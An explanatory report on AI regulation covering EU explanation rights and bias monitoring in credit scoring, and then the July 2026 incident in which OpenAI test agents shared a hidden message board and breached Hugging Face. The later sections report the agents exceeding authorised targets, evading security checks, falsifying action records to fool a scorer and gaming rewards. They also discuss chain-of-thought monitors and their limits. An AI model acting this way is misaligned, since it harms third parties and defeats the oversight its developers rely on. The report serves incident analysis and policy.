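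For now, CK's firmest right is the one in the GDPR, which the amendments did not change. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in the summer of 2026 that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them.

Official guidance on the AI Act's duties is also incomplete. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. On 26 September, it published a draft and a reporting template, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and asked for comments. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes further draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published its own advice on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

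### A faithful account or enough to contest a decision

The law's wording gives some support to the view that an explanation must be faithful to the model. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and it ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the result it gave CK differed from the actual one. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could provide false information. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, high-risk systems should enable deployers to understand how the systems work. A person given a false reason may also waste her one chance to object by contesting something that played no part in the decision.

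The case for the other reading starts from the explanation's main purpose, which, according to the Court, is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. According to *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a business manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. A list of a neural network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would not help people do any of these things.

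The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Suzuki and Wang proved that an explanation of a complex and accurate system cannot be both short and completely faithful, so a court that requires a concise explanation cannot also require a complete one, though it can require that everything the company says be true. On the most natural reading of the judgment, the law requires a selective account that is faithful on the points a person needs to contest the decision. An explanation that cites "equal weighting" fails this test if the weights were unequal, even if it is easy to understand.

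A short statement about one decision can meet this standard even if nobody understands the whole model. If the agency reruns CK's application with €300 more income and the result changes, it can truthfully report this without knowing why the network responded that way. Such a statement covers only the changes the agency tried. It does not show that the system treats other people fairly, or that refusing CK was justified.

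### What monitoring can add

Article 72 covers some of what an individual explanation leaves out. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

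A provider can find patterns that no applicant or single deployer would notice. Suppose one phone company receives applications from 100 women and 100 men, and the system refuses 12 of the women and 9 of the men. If the system ignored sex, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. If the provider combines data from 50 such companies and finds 600 refusals among 5,000 women and 450 among 5,000 men, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a million times. Every woman among the 600 could have received a true explanation of her own refusal without learning of the pattern. (Combined data can also hide bias at one company, as in the example of the ten employers, so the provider has to look at both.)

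To look for ethnic bias, a provider usually needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly. The July 2026 amendments let more organisations use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They also prohibit passing the data to other parties, which could make it hard for a provider to combine records from several phone companies.

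Monitoring also misses wrongful refusals, which is where CK most needs help. Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them later fail to pay. The provider can calculate a default rate of 5% among those accepted, but not how many of the 300 refused applicants would have paid. The data would look the same whether the system had wrongly refused 50 people or 200. The lender could find out by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it accepted 30 of the 300 and 20 paid, about 200 of the 300 refusals would probably be mistakes. Few lenders would want to do this often, so complaints from people like CK remain an important source of evidence about wrongful refusals.

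When a provider finds serious harm, Article 73 requires the provider to report it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act post-market monitoring guide*, the deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for widespread or especially severe incidents.

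Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against the 600 women could count. A provider can find discrimination only by comparing groups, so it is easier to miss than a death and may go unreported. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious enough to report. A cautious provider might report a gap of three percentage points, while another might decide to investigate for longer.

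Other authorities may help to find such patterns. Under the amended Act, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority if their work requires it. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act can complain to that authority. New York relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring law, with poor results. The EU's system has an advantage because the provider must collect evidence even if no one complains, but the provider also has the most to lose from what it finds.

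### When a general-purpose language model decides

A phone company could also ask a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, whether to accept CK's application. She would have the same GDPR right. The company could easily get a fluent explanation by asking the model for one, but this would be weak evidence of the principles "actually applied", since language models whose hiring decisions changed with a candidate's apparent race or sex never mentioned that influence.

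The company could rerun the application with a higher income, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. Suppose the model accepts CK in 40 of 100 runs with her actual income and in 60 of 100 with €300 more. The company could then estimate that the extra income would have raised her chance of acceptance by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, but it could not say that the income would have changed the result. The reruns would also need the same prompt and the same version of the model, because a small change to either can alter the outcome.

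Listing the data used would also be harder. A conventional scoring system has a fixed set of inputs, but a language model that reads six months of bank statements might pick up signs of illness, religion or a recent divorce. The company could truthfully tell CK that it used her bank statements, and she still would not know which entries affected the result.

Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of that system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The July 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that did so anyway would have to explain and monitor a model whose internals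 it could not examine, with no right under this provision to the original provider's help.

Supervision also depends on who built the system. If one company or group makes both the model and the scoring system, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, normally supervises the scoring system instead of the national authority. Exceptions include many systems from banks and other financial institutions. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to the system and explain the system, and can appoint independent experts to help. With that access, the experts could run thousands of matched applications through it, as researchers did with résumés. If the phone company builds its own scoring system on someone else's model, the national authority is responsible for this work.

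A separate duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most capable models, whatever their customers use them for.

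## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the rules on reporting AI incidents

EU law requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and California and New York have passed similar rules. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. What OpenAI had to report depends partly on what the agents were trying to do, which investigators had to infer mainly from what the agents had written.

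### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some that were stuck found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July they obtained internal credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. An unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol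 for the rest.

The attack could not have improved any agent's score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of METR's findings, reports that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether flags had been obtained by cheating.

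OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in, and announced the link the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July alarm had not understood that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered.

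### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Their two main sources of data were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. Neither source contained the models' activations.

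The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. But the company kept the weights in restricted storage, so in principle someone with access could still run the transcripts through the model and recompute most of the activations.

METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where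 the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Having more data made a large difference to the investigation. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. To check the larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the collection for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for 99 of the messages, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the collection at about 4.7%.

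The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as originally planned, the public might never have heard about this from an outside source.

### Motives taken from written reasoning

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

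| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find task solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Even if they are all correct, they do not prove that 97 agents attacked because of the scorer. An agent might have joined because hundreds of others had, and then written down a reason that fitted its task.

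Anyone able to run the model could test this. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents join the attack under the original conditions, but only 20 of 100 do when the prompt states that the scorer checks only the flag. The mistaken belief about the scorer would then account for at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.9, or 78%, of the attacks. Without access to the model, METR could not run such an experiment.

The transcripts are stronger evidence that agents recognised a boundary and crossed it, because statements showing this count against the agents and are hard to explain as attempts to look good. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

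### Why the reasoning was more reliable than some of the actions

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false results that agents had deliberately placed in the record of their actions, which an investigator would normally trust more than an agent's account of its reasons. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

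A separate search found no agent trying to falsify its chain of thought. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI also found that the models reasoned very explicitly about these attempts at deception. The written reasoning so helped expose errors in the record of actions. It might not help again if later models expect someone to read it or need to write less of it.

METR's heavy use of AI to read the transcripts is a more serious weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted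 malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, the AI analyst did not clearly state that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, built on the same model, then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.

METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. This matters most for negative findings, such as the finding that attempts to deceive people were rare. Anyone with the transcripts can check the extracts that the analyst selected, but would have to reread the transcripts to find what it left out. A model from another developer would at least have been less likely to share the bias.

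### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI looked for causes in the model's training, which METR's inquiry did not cover. It used monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over time. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, an agent that had to recreate a software library gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score.

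This is good evidence that the model had opportunities to learn the habit. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. That caution is appropriate because many things change together during training. Training a similar model without those rewards and comparing the two would test the link directly.

OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved the monitors for its retrospective review using lessons from the incident. If the current system has the same improvements, its success on this case is not a fair measure of how well it would detect the next incident.

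Detection was also only part of the problem. Staff had already traced the June alert to agents using a message board, but they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor would.

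### What internals can add about motive

Anthropic had more direct access when it investigated its own 2026 incidents, because it could examine the models' internals. In the four cases where prompts had described a simulation, Claude may have mistaken the real target for part of an exercise, or it may have recognised a real system and attacked it anyway. The commands could be identical either way, and Claude might not say in its written reasoning whether it thought the target was real.

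Activations can help to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of transgressing is a reason not to treat all such actions as innocent mistakes. But the evidence is about the model's behaviour in general, so it does not show what Mythos 5 represented in any particular run of the British test.

Natural language autoencoders often invent details, so a reading of this kind needs support from other evidence. The prompt shows what the model had been told, and the transcript shows whether it had encountered signs that the target was real. A stronger check would be to suppress the model's representation of a simulation and rerun the situation in a safe copy of the environment. If the model then stopped attacking, the mistaken belief that it was in a simulation probably contributed to the original attack.

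METR cannot use the transcripts that Anthropic assembled for it to confirm a claim about activations. It would need access to the model or to recordings of the model's internal activity.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Three sets of rules deal specifically with developers of the most capable models. The first is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The second is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to adopt much of California's approach. The third is the EU's AI Act, together with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes one way to meet the Act's duties. Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they choose to sign the Code.

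| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary if necessary |
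| Incident report due | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage safety risks; anonymous channel at large developers | General state labour law | EU whistleblower law; signatories also promise not to retaliate |
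| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires a developer to report what it finds inside a model. A California incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Code requires more, including a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, such as the prompts and any safeguards that failed. A developer could provide all of this from transcripts.

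The Code allows for evidence from a model's internals. It tells developers to give their evaluation teams access to activations and chains of thought where appropriate. Its examples of possible safeguards include methods for making chains of thought transparent and "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". It does not require such guarantees, which nobody can yet provide for a leading model's general behaviour.

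### What OpenAI had to report

Under SB 53, a break-in at another company is not automatically a critical safety incident. Two of the law's four categories, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, apply only if someone is killed or injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nothing in METR's or OpenAI's findings suggests harm on that scale.

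The remaining category fits better. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception, but the exclusion probably does not apply because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The agents also evaded some of OpenAI's automated security checks. But most of the deception METR found was aimed at a scorer, and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe.

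The legal duty to report may therefore depend on the agents' motives, and the main evidence of those motives is the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could reasonably have reported the breach while the motives were still in doubt, because an early warning system should collect reports of events like 700 agents attacking another company.

If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. If the 5 July compromise of its own service already qualified as reportable, the deadline was 20 July. A public announcement does not replace a report to the state, and California exempts these reports from its public records law. Outsiders therefore cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report or how it described the agents' motives.

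The RAISE Act was not yet in force. A developer that made a similar discovery after January 2027 would have to report it to New York within 72 hours if it met the act's definition of a reportable incident.

In the EU, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The clearest basis for a report is GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. It accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but OpenAI says Sol agents reproduced an attack and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The European Commission could not fine developers like OpenAI until 2 August, after the breach.

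Other duties under California law cover the research model more directly. Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. They also have to regularly send the state summaries of how they assessed these risks. These duties apply even if a developer never releases the model.

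Whistleblower protection might have helped in May or June, when employees knew about the message board before the responsible leaders understood it. SB 53 mainly protects employees who assess or manage critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another might not have met that standard. It would have been more useful to have an ordinary internal procedure for reporting strange observations before anyone knew how serious they were.

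### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can investigate AI companies without an AI-specific statute. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

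The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, it would compare what a company told the public with what the company knew. Internal alerts and staff messages may be better evidence of this than a model's activations. The FTC can also compel companies to produce documents, whereas METR had to work with what OpenAI agreed to share.

### What evidence persuades outsiders

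In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade people outside the field. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model will look for reasons to doubt a warning about it. If the warning comes from a probe or an autoencoder, they can say the tool is unproven. A harmful action is much harder to dismiss, especially if other people can reproduce it. Greenblatt accepts that tools for reading internals may help researchers find such actions.

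An official who doesn't know a probe's false-alarm rate can't tell how much an alarm should raise their estimate that a model is dangerous. Suppose the official starts with an estimate of 10%, and the probe flags 90% of dangerous models. If it also flags 5% of safe models, an alarm raises the estimate to 67%. If it flags half of safe models, an alarm raises the estimate to only 17%. A confirmed break-in at another company is strong evidence of danger without this calculation, because very few safe models would do that.

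The political response to the breach also fits Greenblatt's view. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill cites the breach as an example. Nobody had yet published any evidence from the models' activations.

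But behavioural evidence can arrive too late, as it did here, after the agents had compromised another company. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may provide no such evidence before its release. Behaviour also may not show what the developer should fix. If the agents attacked because they had impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about the scorer, a better test might prevent a repeat. If they had learned to break through any barrier to a high score, the developer would need to change the model or its training.

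Evidence from a model's internals is more persuasive when it leads to a claim people can check without trusting the tool. When Anthropic's autoencoders suggested why Claude Opus 4.6 was answering English prompts in other languages, researchers looked for faulty training data and found it. Similarly, if activations from the Hugging Face attack suggested that fear of the scorer was driving the agents, investigators could predict that fewer agents would attack if the prompt described the scorer correctly. They could then test that prediction, and an official could understand the result without knowing what an activation is.

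This is largely consistent with Greenblatt's argument, because the final evidence is still behavioural. It also requires access to the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to appoint independent experts to do so. It is much less clear that outsiders can insist on running the experiment on a research model that a developer has never put on the market.
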